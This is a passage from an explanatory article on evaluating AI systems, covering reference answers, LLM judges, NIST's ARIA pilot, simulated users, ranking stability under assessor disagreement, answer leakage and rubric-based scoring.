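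Gemma 3 wasn't dependable either. On a similar question, where the correct answer was "TRUE, SECTION C", it gave 100 to the gold answer and to two systems that had answered "FALSE". When the organisers shuffled the words of an answer or swapped in an unrelated text, its average rating fell from 82.90 to 32.86, although such answers deserved close to 0. Šindelář and Bojar add that, in their experience, LLM judges tend to rate other models' output above human work. That tendency is a reason to be cautious about Llama's ranking of the newer systems in the contracts study, even though its choices had matched the professors' majority well.

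When a judge prefers a system's answer to the expert's, testers should check the judge before they replace the reference. In the contracts study, 16 professors independently favoured the AI answers, which is much stronger evidence than a low mark from one small model.

If the reference is weaker than a system's answer, the expert can revise it with material from the systems, as BioASQ's experts do, or adopt the system's answer. Both remedies need a careful expert. Šindelář and Bojar found that the Teacher systems generally wrote very poor reference answers to their own questions, though these were small models and stronger ones would probably do better. A reference based on one system's draft may also favour that system's later versions, because they are likely to choose similar points. For the tenant item, the lawyer could add the inspection report from Answer C to her own four points and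 then rescore every system against the new list.

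## What can a fixed prompt not show?

An expert can write a reference answer before the test only if the question won't change during it. Testers therefore use a fixed prompt, which stays the same whatever the system says. This also makes the comparison fair, because every system gets the same prompt. But the test then covers only cases where someone asks one question and has nothing to add.

A fixed prompt doesn't test how well a system asks questions, responds to new facts or clears up misunderstandings. In the deposit item, Answer B's question about where the tenant lives may be the best first reply, but nobody answers it and it scores nothing. In a real conversation, the tenant might name the city, then mention two messages later that the deposit went to a former flatmate and not the landlord, which could change the advice completely. The tenant might also misunderstand "itemised deductions",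 and a good adviser would notice and explain again.

Experts can't write a reference for every way the conversation might go. Suppose a system could sensibly ask any of five questions, and the tenant could give any of three answers to each. Three exchanges without a repeated question could then go 15 × 12 × 9 = 1,620 ways.

Tools cause a different problem, because a system that searches the web may find a newer deadline than the one in the lawyer's reference and lose credit for it. Testers can switch off the search or supply a saved set of documents, but then they learn nothing about how well the system finds current law.

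### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST scored summaries against model summaries written by people in the early 2000s, but it uses no ideal answers for chatbots in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) argue in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that people use language models for too many purposes, in too many settings, for "ground truth"-style tests to measure accuracy or assess harm. Trained annotators therefore judge the conversations, and participants fill in questionnaires.

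In the pilot, ARIA 0.1, five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each of its three scenarios stands in for a more serious risk:

- TV Spoilers: the application discusses a series without revealing anything beyond the episode the user has reached. This represents the protection of privileged or dangerous information.
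- Meal Planner: the application suggests food that suits the user's diet. This represents the risk of serving some groups worse than others.
- Pathfinder: the application gives travel advice. This represents the risk of confident false statements.

NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, it sent preset prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it as they might in ordinary life.

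A script can have several turns without responding to anything the system says. NIST (2025) lists in full its three preset prompts for television, eight for meals and five for travel. Some are worded as follow-ups, but NIST wrote them in advance. The meal prompts begin with hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, followed by requests for versions for a vegetarian, for under $50 and for someone with a nut allergy. In the last meal prompt, the user complains that the ingredients don't include cheese, which would make no sense if the application had just suggested cheeseburgers.

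Field testers chose their own series, diet or trip and kept writing until they felt they had the information they needed. They then rated the application on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and said whether they would cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they tried, how many worked and how much effort the attacks took.

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues:

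| Subject of the annotation | Annotators | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Risks and broken rules | 4 | 964 |
| Usefulness and currency of the information | 2 | 391 |
| Style, such as confidence or persuasiveness | 2 | 100 |
| Quality and relevance of the content | 2 | 65 |
| Course of the conversation | 2 | 62 |

An application broke its rules if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information. Of the 964 risk annotations, 185 recorded a violation and 445 recorded none. In another 111 the annotator couldn't tell, and in the other 223 the question didn't apply because of an earlier answer. NIST also reports a "calibrated" set with 49 violations and 218 non-violations. Violations make up 29 per cent of the clear verdicts in the first set and 18 per cent in the second, so even without a reference answer, the result depends on how the testers handle the judgements.

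### Why the three levels are hard to compare

NIST converted the annotations and questionnaire answers to a risk scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published example results for three applications. The last row of the table is recalculated from NIST's component scores, using only the five annotator questions that all three levels share.

| Risk score | Travel planner | TV application | Meal planner |
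|---|---|---|---|
| Preset prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Adversarial testing | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Ordinary use, five shared questions only | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

The meal planner seems more than twice as risky on preset prompts as in ordinary use, while the TV application seems much riskier in ordinary use. But the levels also differ in the questions used to score them. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows that the preset-prompt score comes entirely from the five shared questions. The other two levels add annotator questions, on matters such as superfluous information, and questionnaires that differ between red teamers and field testers.

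For the TV application, these additions explain most of the gap between preset prompts and ordinary use, which shrinks from 2.00 points to 0.59 when only the shared questions are counted. In the field testers' questionnaires, the application had a risk score of 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but 0 for revealing spoilers, perhaps because it told people very little.

The meal planner's gap hardly changes. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the model may handle automated prompts poorly, or that the preset prompts may not resemble real meal planning. The first possibility can't explain much of the gap, because annotators also gave the field conversations low risk scores on the same five questions. The other two remain possible, but the high score comes from a small sample, so the test needs repeating.

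Some of the extra questions may reveal little about the applications. The three applications' scores for superfluous information were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. Because the applications did different tasks, their scores would be unlikely to match so closely if the question measured real differences between them.

NIST rules out comparing the applications with each other because each did a different task. The travel planner's lower score doesn't show that it is better than the meal planner, since travel questions may be easier. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. The scores come from questionnaires by 19 field testers and 51 red teamers and from expert annotations of 196 sessions, fewer than the 508 dialogues annotated in the whole pilot.

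NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also says that ARIA is not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. The pilot is more useful for finding faults to investigate, such as the meal planner's trouble with preset prompts. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for others who want to run similar evaluations.

### Medical advice with and without a user

ARIA didn't test the applications on the same cases with and without users. An Oxford-led team made that comparison for medical advice in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). About 1,300 people in the UK read descriptions of medical problems and had to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The team randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any source they liked.

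When the models received the full descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group. Some users left out important symptoms. In other conversations, the model mentioned the right condition but the user didn't include it in their answer.

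The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and explain things more clearly. The participants were also acting out written cases, and someone who is really in pain might describe it differently. Still, the gap is far too large to treat the models' score alone as an estimate of how well people would do with a model's help.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models, including the newer GPT-5, on real patients' questions over several turns. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. The later questions may have been harder, so the conversation itself may not have caused the whole drop.

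### The same task spread over several messages

Researchers can isolate the effect of conversation by keeping the task the same and changing only when the system receives the information. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, mathematics, summarising and other tasks. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready, then gives the other facts one at a time. The answer is five hours either way, so the original answer key still works.

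A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It was given all the facts and chose which to reveal next, so a system could get a relevant fact by asking a sensible question. The team tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, performance was 39 per cent lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. When the team put the separate facts into one message as a list, the models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

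Each model tried each instruction ten times. Laban and colleagues used the spread of the scores to measure consistency:

unreliability = 90th percentile of the scores − 10th percentile of the scores

The models' 90th-percentile scores, which represent their best attempts, fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. They tended to answer too early, make assumptions about missing details and then stick to their first attempt. On four of the tasks, restating all the facts at the end raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it achieved when given the complete instruction at the start.

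Laban and colleagues think real conversations would probably cause larger losses, because their simulated user always supplied everything the model needed and rarely behaved unexpectedly. But the simulated user also revealed one fact per message, which is an unusually slow way to explain a problem. The team tested whether this mattered on 31 instructions, and both models became less reliable even when the information came in only two parts.

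The effect persists in newer models, though its size varies a lot. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) had the user add details, change earlier ones and switch tasks, each twice. Every conversation ended with the original problem, so they could again use the original answer key.

| Accuracy (%) | Mathematics: one message | Mathematics: changing request | Programming: one message | Programming: changing request |
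|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 | 80.5 | 86 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 | 82.0 | 86 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 | 78.5 | 76 | 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 | 82.0 | 72 | 0 |

The mathematics set had 200 problems, but the programming set had only 50, so each programming problem was worth two points. GPT 5.1 scored zero partly because the test limited it to 100 tool calls per turn. It easily used these up, mostly on searching through the code instead of changing it. With more calls, it might have solved some of the problems.

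The user's messages in this test follow a script, which the software can reword to fit the system's last reply without changing the content. A system that asks a good question receives the next scripted detail, even if that detail doesn't answer the question. The test therefore measures how well a system keeps up with a changing request, but not how well it finds out what the user needs.

Other researchers have found similar problems in longer tasks. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote programs while the user added requirements over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40 to 73 per cent of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that document search improved answers overall, but every search method still did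 worse when the question came in pieces than when it came all at once, and the method that did best on complete questions declined the most.

### Letting the system ask

The simplest way to fix the tenant item is to put the city in the prompt. The lawyer can then write a precise reference, but the item no longer tests whether a system notices that the city is missing. Testers could instead give credit for the question, as the second lawyer's rubric did, but they wouldn't learn what advice Answer B would have led to.

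An interactive test can check both. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), systems receive an incomplete request for changes to a software project and can ask questions. A language model acts as the user and answers from a detailed requirements document that people have checked. To mimic real users, some simulated users change their minds partway through.

For the deposit item, the lawyer could write a reference for the final advice and a fact sheet giving the city, the date the tenant moved out and what the landlord has said. A simulated tenant would reveal each fact only when the system asked for it. Answer B would prompt the tenant to name the city, and the testers would score the advice at the end of the conversation. The reference would still be fixed, but systems could reach it in different ways.

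This works only if the simulated tenant follows its rules. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated telecom customer who volunteers a name in the opening message. If the agent was supposed to ask for the name, it no longer has to, and its score may not show the difference. The benchmark therefore scores the simulated user separately from the agent, based on how well the user follows its instructions, not how closely it resembles a person.

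### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and shop customers. A language model normally plays the customer. In this study, the people and the simulated users each played the customer on the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

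For each behaviour, such as politeness or how often the customer expresses doubt, they calculated:

similarity = 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H) × 100

where M is the figure for the simulated users and H the figure for people. If people expressed doubt in 10 per cent of their messages and a simulated user did so in 20 per cent, the similarity would be 2 × 10 ÷ 30 × 100, or about 67. The team combined four groups of behaviours with two other measures: whether the agent succeeded about as often, and whether the simulated user rated the service as people did.

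The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave complete information early and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they adjusted without comment, while people were more likely to object. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this creates an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people. For example, such a simulated tenant might name the city in the first message, so a system that never asks questions would be at no disadvantage.

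Outside OpenAI's GPT series, a language model's general ability didn't reliably predict how closely it resembled people when simulating users. Four models specially trained to act as users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Simulated users also gave the agent higher ratings than people did, so they are doubtful substitutes for people in rating the agent as well as in talking to it.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of simulated user also affects the score. GPT-4o was always the agent being tested, but its success rate on 115 shop tasks was 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did.

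The researchers then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The 18 included three at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent never completed with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed. By design, its average success rate with simulated customers was 50 per cent. With American participants it was 45.2 per cent. The two rates differed by an average of 15.1 points at the individual levels, but errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the overall average.

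On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with Americans and never with the simulated customer. Chance may explain some of that difference, because the team had picked tasks that the agent failed in all five simulated runs, and it might have succeeded at a few of them in a sixth. Chance is less likely to explain the gap on tasks where the agent succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation but only 39.0 per cent with Americans. Each difficulty level had just three tasks, so one unusual task could change these figures considerably.

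The simulation also matched real results better for some people than for others. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with the first group and 39.4 per cent with the second. A test that used only simulated customers would have missed both differences.

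Researchers are starting to check simulated users in more detail. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares the full range of behaviour in real and simulated users, since a simulation can match the average person and still leave out unusual ones. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) measures, among other things, how much of the information in a conversation comes from the user. A housing charity could make the same checks with a few dozen of its tenants. If the real tenants usually left out the city and the simulated ones usually supplied it, the charity would know that its test was too easy before relying on the scores.

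## Can the ranking be trusted when the scores cannot?

The scores in a shared task can all be wrong and still identify the right winner, as long as the errors don't change the entrants' order. If a strict lawyer gives every system ten points less than a lenient colleague would, the ranking stays the same. The strongest evidence that rankings hold up despite such differences between graders comes from NIST's tests of search systems.

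### Voorhees's experiments

One TREC assessor normally decides which documents are relevant to a topic, and another might well decide differently. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) investigated whether changing the assessor would change which systems ranked higher.

The experiment used three independent sets of judgements for each of 48 topics from TREC-4, the fourth TREC evaluation, according to NIST's outline. One set came from the original assessor and two from other assessors, and NIST counts 14 people in all. The second and third assessors judged only some of the documents, up to 200 per topic that the first assessor had called relevant and 200 that the first had called irrelevant (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*). Picking one of three assessors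 for each topic gives 3⁴⁸ possible answer keys, so Voorhees ranked the systems with a sample of these keys and compared the rankings.

The assessors disagreed a lot. Their overlap, the number of documents both called relevant divided by the number at least one did, was around 0.4. For example, if two assessors each called 70 documents relevant and 40 of those were the same, at least one of them called 100 documents relevant, and the overlap is 40 ÷ 100.

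To compare two rankings, Voorhees used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of systems:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose two assessors score four systems:

| System | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| W | 70 | 58 |
| X | 64 | 49 |
| Y | 62 | 51 |
| Z | 40 | 30 |

Every score falls by at least ten points, but only one of the six pairs, X and Y, changes order. Tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and opposite rankings have a tau of −1.

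NIST's slide *Consistency* reports an average tau of 0.938 between rankings on the TREC-4 topics, with only about 3 per cent of pairs changing places. NIST also reports similar results for other queries, scoring measures and types of assessor. On TREC-6, Voorhees compared the official judgements with a separately created set. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) gives a tau of 0.896 for that comparison, although the kappa for the judgements themselves was only 0.52. Under Voorhees's convention, which *NormasTCU* (2026) describes, rankings with a tau of 0.9 or more are equivalent for practical purposes, and those below 0.8 differ noticeably.

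NIST also ran the experiment on question answering, where judges decide whether an answer is correct. NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)* describes 100,003 alternative keys, each made by taking one judge's verdict for each question. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports an average tau of 0.963 between the rankings these keys produce, and 0.956 between those rankings and the one from NIST's adjudicated key.

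These experiments support reference-based scoring only indirectly. They changed who judged the outputs, whereas using a second housing lawyer would change the text that every output has to match. The 11 keys for one leadership test, described earlier, show that a larger change can matter much more.

### When the errors favour nobody

The ranking holds because an assessor's quirks usually help and harm all the systems about equally, and partly cancel out over many topics. The same reasoning applies to mistakes in the reference answers. Suppose the reference answers are wrong on 10 of 100 items, and two systems correctly answer 80 and 70 per cent of the other 90. If neither repeats the expert's mistakes, they score 72 and 63 per cent, and the better system still ranks first. But if the weaker system has learned from the same expert's earlier answers and repeats all ten mistakes, it scores 73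 per cent and ranks first instead.

Entrants can also gain an advantage by helping to build the reference. TREC's assessors judge only documents that some system has ranked highly, and the scoring treats the rest as irrelevant, so a new system can miss out on credit for good documents that nobody had found before. CLEF, a European series of evaluation campaigns, describes a check called "Leave Out Uniques", in which the organisers remove the relevant documents that only one team found, rescore everyone and see how far any system drops. When Lawrie and colleagues left out each team in turn in the 2024 foreign-language track, the order remained stable. BioASQ's organisers could run a similar check by removing the material that experts had taken from one team's answers.

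Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment on a popular 2019 test with 43 short search queries. Eight researchers made the new judgements, with two researchers assigned to each query. They often disagreed about what the searcher wanted. On a query about whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in "main Paris", one accepted passages that merely placed the airport near the city, while the other wanted travel details. Yet tau was 0.879 for rankings based only on the new judgements, and 0.897 for mixtures of old and new.

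Among the remaining changes, systems that used language models, or had learned from their output, moved the most. They often swapped places with other kinds of neural system, even when the scores were far apart. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same test have fitted some systems to the original assessors' interpretations. The experiment doesn't prove that cause, but it shows that errors can affect one type of system more than others.

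The method also fails when systems do as well as the assessors. Parry and colleagues treated their own annotators as search systems and scored them against the original judgements. The best combination reached 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the reported scores of the leading systems were between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored 0.85 would match the original assessors better than other competent people do. It might be a better search system, or it might have learned those assessors' preferences, and there is no way to tell which from the score.

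### Replacing the assessor with a language model

Researchers can repeat the experiment more cheaply with LLM judges. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* reports that earlier studies typically found a tau above 0.85 between rankings from human and LLM judgements, although the LLM judges often gave higher grades. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) likewise found mildly inflated scores and broadly stable rankings. Inflation doesn't change a ranking if it raises every system's score equally.

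But a high tau across all systems can hide disagreement about the order of the best ones, because most pairs in a large competition are easy to order. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares NIST's assessors with a group of language models on 46 sets of search results for 22 complex requests. It reports strong agreement on overall scores and weaker agreement on single requests.

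Their published scores for the first 30 results show that the assessors and the models chose the same top two and the same top ten. Within that top ten, however, they ordered 11 of the 45 pairs differently, which gives a tau of only 0.51. The assessors' scores for their fourth- to ninth-placed entries were within 0.013 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, so neither order is strong evidence of which of those six is best.

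Agreement was lower on written reports, which are closer to the long answers in reference-based tests. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) compared scores given mostly by people with scores from an automatic judge built on Llama 3 70B. The judge used questions and answers written by NIST's assessors to check what each report covered. Tau was 0.663 for whether the cited documents supported each sentence, 0.549 for coverage and 0.622 for the two combined. In the multilingual contest, the entry that came second on the mostly human scores came 21st with the automatic judge.

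| Multilingual entry | Combined score, mostly human | Combined score, automatic |
|---|---|---|
| First on the human scores | 0.145 | 0.562 |
| Second on the human scores | 0.137 | 0.493 |
| First on the automatic scores | 0.124 | 0.577 |

The human scores aren't a perfect standard either. After an error in distributing the work, another language model supplied 7,961 of the 25,032 judgements about citations. Llama 3 70B is also old, and a current model might agree more closely with the assessors.

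Other results are mixed. In *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025), an LLM judge put the ten best systems in the same order as people did. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), LLM judges had difficulty ordering closely matched systems, and in one comparison involving a Gemini-based system, their judgements showed a significant difference that human judgements did not. Human judgements can also disrupt a ranking. On one measure in *NormasTCU*, rankings from LLM judges had a tau of 0.79 to 0.87 with the reference ranking, while one human annotator's judgements moved the third-placed system to ninth.

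### Is the lead larger than chance?

Voorhees changed the assessors but kept the same topics. A ranking that stays the same under every assessor can still change with a new set of questions, because the original questions may have happened to suit a particular system.

For items marked right or wrong, the standard error shows how much a score would typically vary from one random set of items to another. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of items:

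standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A system that scores 80 per cent on 100 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points. Its score on a very large set of similar items could plausibly be from about 72 to 88 per cent. To halve the standard error, testers need four times as many items.

Luck matters even more when many systems compete. If ten equally good systems each had an expected score of 80 per cent and their luck was independent, the winner would score about 86 per cent on average.

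Suppose a second system scores 76 per cent. If the two had answered separate sets of 100 items, the standard error of the 4-point difference would be about 5.9 points. But in a shared task both answer the same items, and their results might look like this:

| | Second system right | Second system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First system right | 74 | 6 |
| First system wrong | 2 | 18 |

The 92 items on which both succeed or both fail don't help to separate them. Only the other eight do, and the first system won six of those. With b items that only the first system gets right and c that only the second does, the standard error of the difference is:

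√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(8 − 16 ÷ 100) ÷ 100 = 0.028

Comparing the systems item by item cuts the standard error from 5.9 points to 2.8, because an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. Even so, eight tosses of a fair coin would split 6 to 2 or more unevenly about 29 per cent of the time, so the organisers should call these two a tie. If the same proportions held on 400 items, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the lead would be fairly convincing.

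This arithmetic doesn't account for a bad reference. Another thousand items written by the same lawyer would reduce the effect of luck, but a system that shares her habits would keep its advantage.

### Leaked answers

A leak gives a system information about the test that it shouldn't have, most obviously when the reference answers are in its training data. Suppose 20 of 100 answers have leaked to one developer, whose system would otherwise get 70 per cent right. If it gets those 20 right and 70 per cent of the rest, it scores 76 per cent and overtakes a system that scored 75 without leaked answers. A leak that helped every system equally would narrow the gaps between scores but keep the ranking the same. However, developers train their models on different data, so a leak can help some systems more than others.

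Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, consider leakage the most important problem in testing generative AI. They would treat a test as leaked once anyone has "shared [it] online or sent [it] over the wire". In their view, a published test can't stay trustworthy, so the field needs a steady supply of new tasks that many systems attempt at the same time. They describe three ways for competitions to provide this:

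- In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them. The organisers scored the predictions months later, so no reference answers existed to leak.
- For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, mathematicians wrote new problems.
- The Konwinski Prize freezes the submitted systems for three months, then tests them on software problems that people have reported in the meantime.

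Sculley and colleagues did this work at Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their own examples show that competitions can leak answers. In a contest to detect artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so the timestamps revealed the answers. Sculley and colleagues argue that thousands of competitors find such faults quickly.

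They also cite evidence that reusing a test doesn't necessarily make its ranking unreliable. When researchers collected fresh images for ImageNet, a heavily used image-recognition test, the models ranked in almost the same order. But those models learned from a fixed set of training images, whereas a chatbot's training data may include the test itself, so the ImageNet result is less reassuring for language models.

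Keeping a test private protects it against leaks but doesn't make its answers correct. It also prevents outsiders from checking them, which is a particular problem for expert-written answers. FutureHouse could challenge answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* because it could read them. FrontierMath kept its questions private, so outsiders had to rely on Epoch AI's own review to find the errors. Sculley and colleagues accept that private tests are hard to reproduce and would choose robustness over reproducibility.

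Keeping the questions secret is also hard. Competitors can hand over a model to run on an isolated computer, but a company that offers its model only through its own servers receives every question. The organisers then have to trust the company not to store the questions.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the answers secret until the deadline, publish them with the systems' outputs, and write new items for the next round. If each answer takes an hour, a lawyer would need 100 hours to write 100 of them for each round, and organisers would have to rerun some of the old systems to compare one year with another. Publishing only half of the items, as the FACTS Grounding test does, would take less work. If the organisers choose that half at random, the error rate outsiders find in it is also a fair estimate for the hidden half.

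## Do rubrics and head-to-head comparison solve these problems?

Testers who don't want to depend on a single reference answer mainly either score each output against a rubric or have judges compare it blind with an expert's work and count how often it wins. Both methods can give credit to an answer that is better than the expert's, but neither removes disagreement among experts, and testers usually still use fixed prompts.

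### Who writes the criteria

For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 38 people with professional training write rubrics for 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each task was something they might give a junior colleague, such as a memo on how an international vaccine fund raises money from investors. They wrote about 15 to 60 criteria for each task, rated the importance of each criterion, and marked three AI models' answers against them. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, and the researchers banned the use of language models. Reviewers found that 41.4 per cent of the criteria needed improvement at some stage.

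To check the marking, two more people with the same expertise repeated 1,127 of the yes-or-no judgements. Fleiss' kappa was 0.912, which is very high, but it only measures agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion. Experts could still disagree about which criteria to include. For example, one criterion for the vaccine memo gives credit for stating that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. Two analysts could easily agree on whether a memo says this and disagree on whether an investment bank needs to read it.

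*Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test from ByteDance, with 1,346 tasks in fields such as finance, law, education and medicine. Experts wrote at most three tasks each and supplied a reference answer for every task. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafted criteria from the task and the reference answer. Experts revised the drafts and weighted each criterion from 1 to 10, and at least one other expert reviewed the result.

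A rubric drafted from one expert's answer can easily inherit that expert's choices. On the deposit item, the draft would probably require the system to recommend photographs of the flat. Answer C, which recommends the signed inspection report instead, would lose the point. If a lawyer changed the criterion to "recommends reliable evidence of the flat's condition", both answers could earn the point, but the marker would have to decide what counts as reliable. ByteDance's rules favour the narrow version, because every criterion must name concrete content and be plainly true or false.

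The team also dropped tasks that depended on subjective preference, much as BioASQ avoids controversial questions, and kept tasks that current models did poorly on. Selecting for difficulty can increase the share of faulty items, as with *Humanity's Last Exam*.

### How well language models apply a rubric

On ProfBench, the best LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro-F1 of 79.2 out of 100 against the human marking, a figure that can't be compared directly with the experts' kappa. Some judges also marked some systems more harshly than others. GPT-4.1-nano credited o3 with 14.5 percentage points fewer criteria than people did, but Grok 4 with only 0.7 points fewer. That difference could easily reverse the order of two close competitors.

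For each task, ByteDance also had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge one answer that experts had already marked. Liu and colleagues report that the judge's rate of agreement with the experts exceeded its rate of disagreement by 52.0 percentage points. If every case counted as one or the other, the judge agreed 76 per cent of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro itself scored 38.2 per cent on a 245-task subset of the test, the lowest of the 14 models listed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 66.2 per cent. A model that does poorly on the test can still be a usable judge if the criteria specify exactly what to look for, though broader criteria would help it less. Similarly, a human-written reference helped GPT-4o grade questions it couldn't answer.

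ProfBench also provides some evidence on whether rubrics reward length. Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to low, medium and high verbosity. Its reports averaged 3,732, 5,388 and 7,133 characters, and scored 62.2, 65.2 and 66.3 per cent. Nearly doubling the length added only about four points. Nobody asked experts to compare the short and long reports blind, so the gain could reflect better reports or just more chances to meet a criterion.

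### Five ways to give a judge the rubric

Testers also have to decide how the judge should use the rubric. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods at RAND, a US research organisation:

- Single rubric: the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- Metaprompting: a language model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- List of items: the judge marks each required element separately, and the marks are added up.
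- Criteria decomposition: a language model splits a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- Prompt optimisation: software searches for the instructions that produce the smallest error on artificial examples.

They used four datasets that experts had already scored: school essays, chatbots' replies to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. The error is the average difference between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. A dash means the team didn't use that method.

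| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

Across five judge models and four datasets, the single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations and tied for lowest in another. The main exception was biology, where the three smaller models did better with one item at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155.

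RAND's headline result is that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points on two of the datasets. The baselines were weaker models that also used a single rubric, so the reduction shows the benefit of a better judge more than the benefit of the method. The comparison between methods in the table is more informative, although the team tested no reasoning models and all five judges are now old.

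The experiment also can't show whether a rubric has the right criteria, because it measured accuracy against the scores experts gave using the same rubric.

### What happens when the rubric changes

Small changes to a rubric may make it much harder to apply. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a pilot in which AI models answered three-part questions from reference material that often covered only some of the parts. An LLM judge gave a verdict on each part. Mohammadi then labelled 30 parts in each of three rounds, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

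In the first round he and the judge agreed on 28 parts, a kappa of 0.89. In both disagreements, the answer was correct but included an extra claim that the material didn't support. He added a verdict for such answers, and in the next round agreement fell to 18 parts and kappa to 0.45. After he clarified the rules, kappa was 0.52 with the same judge and 0.61 with a stronger one.

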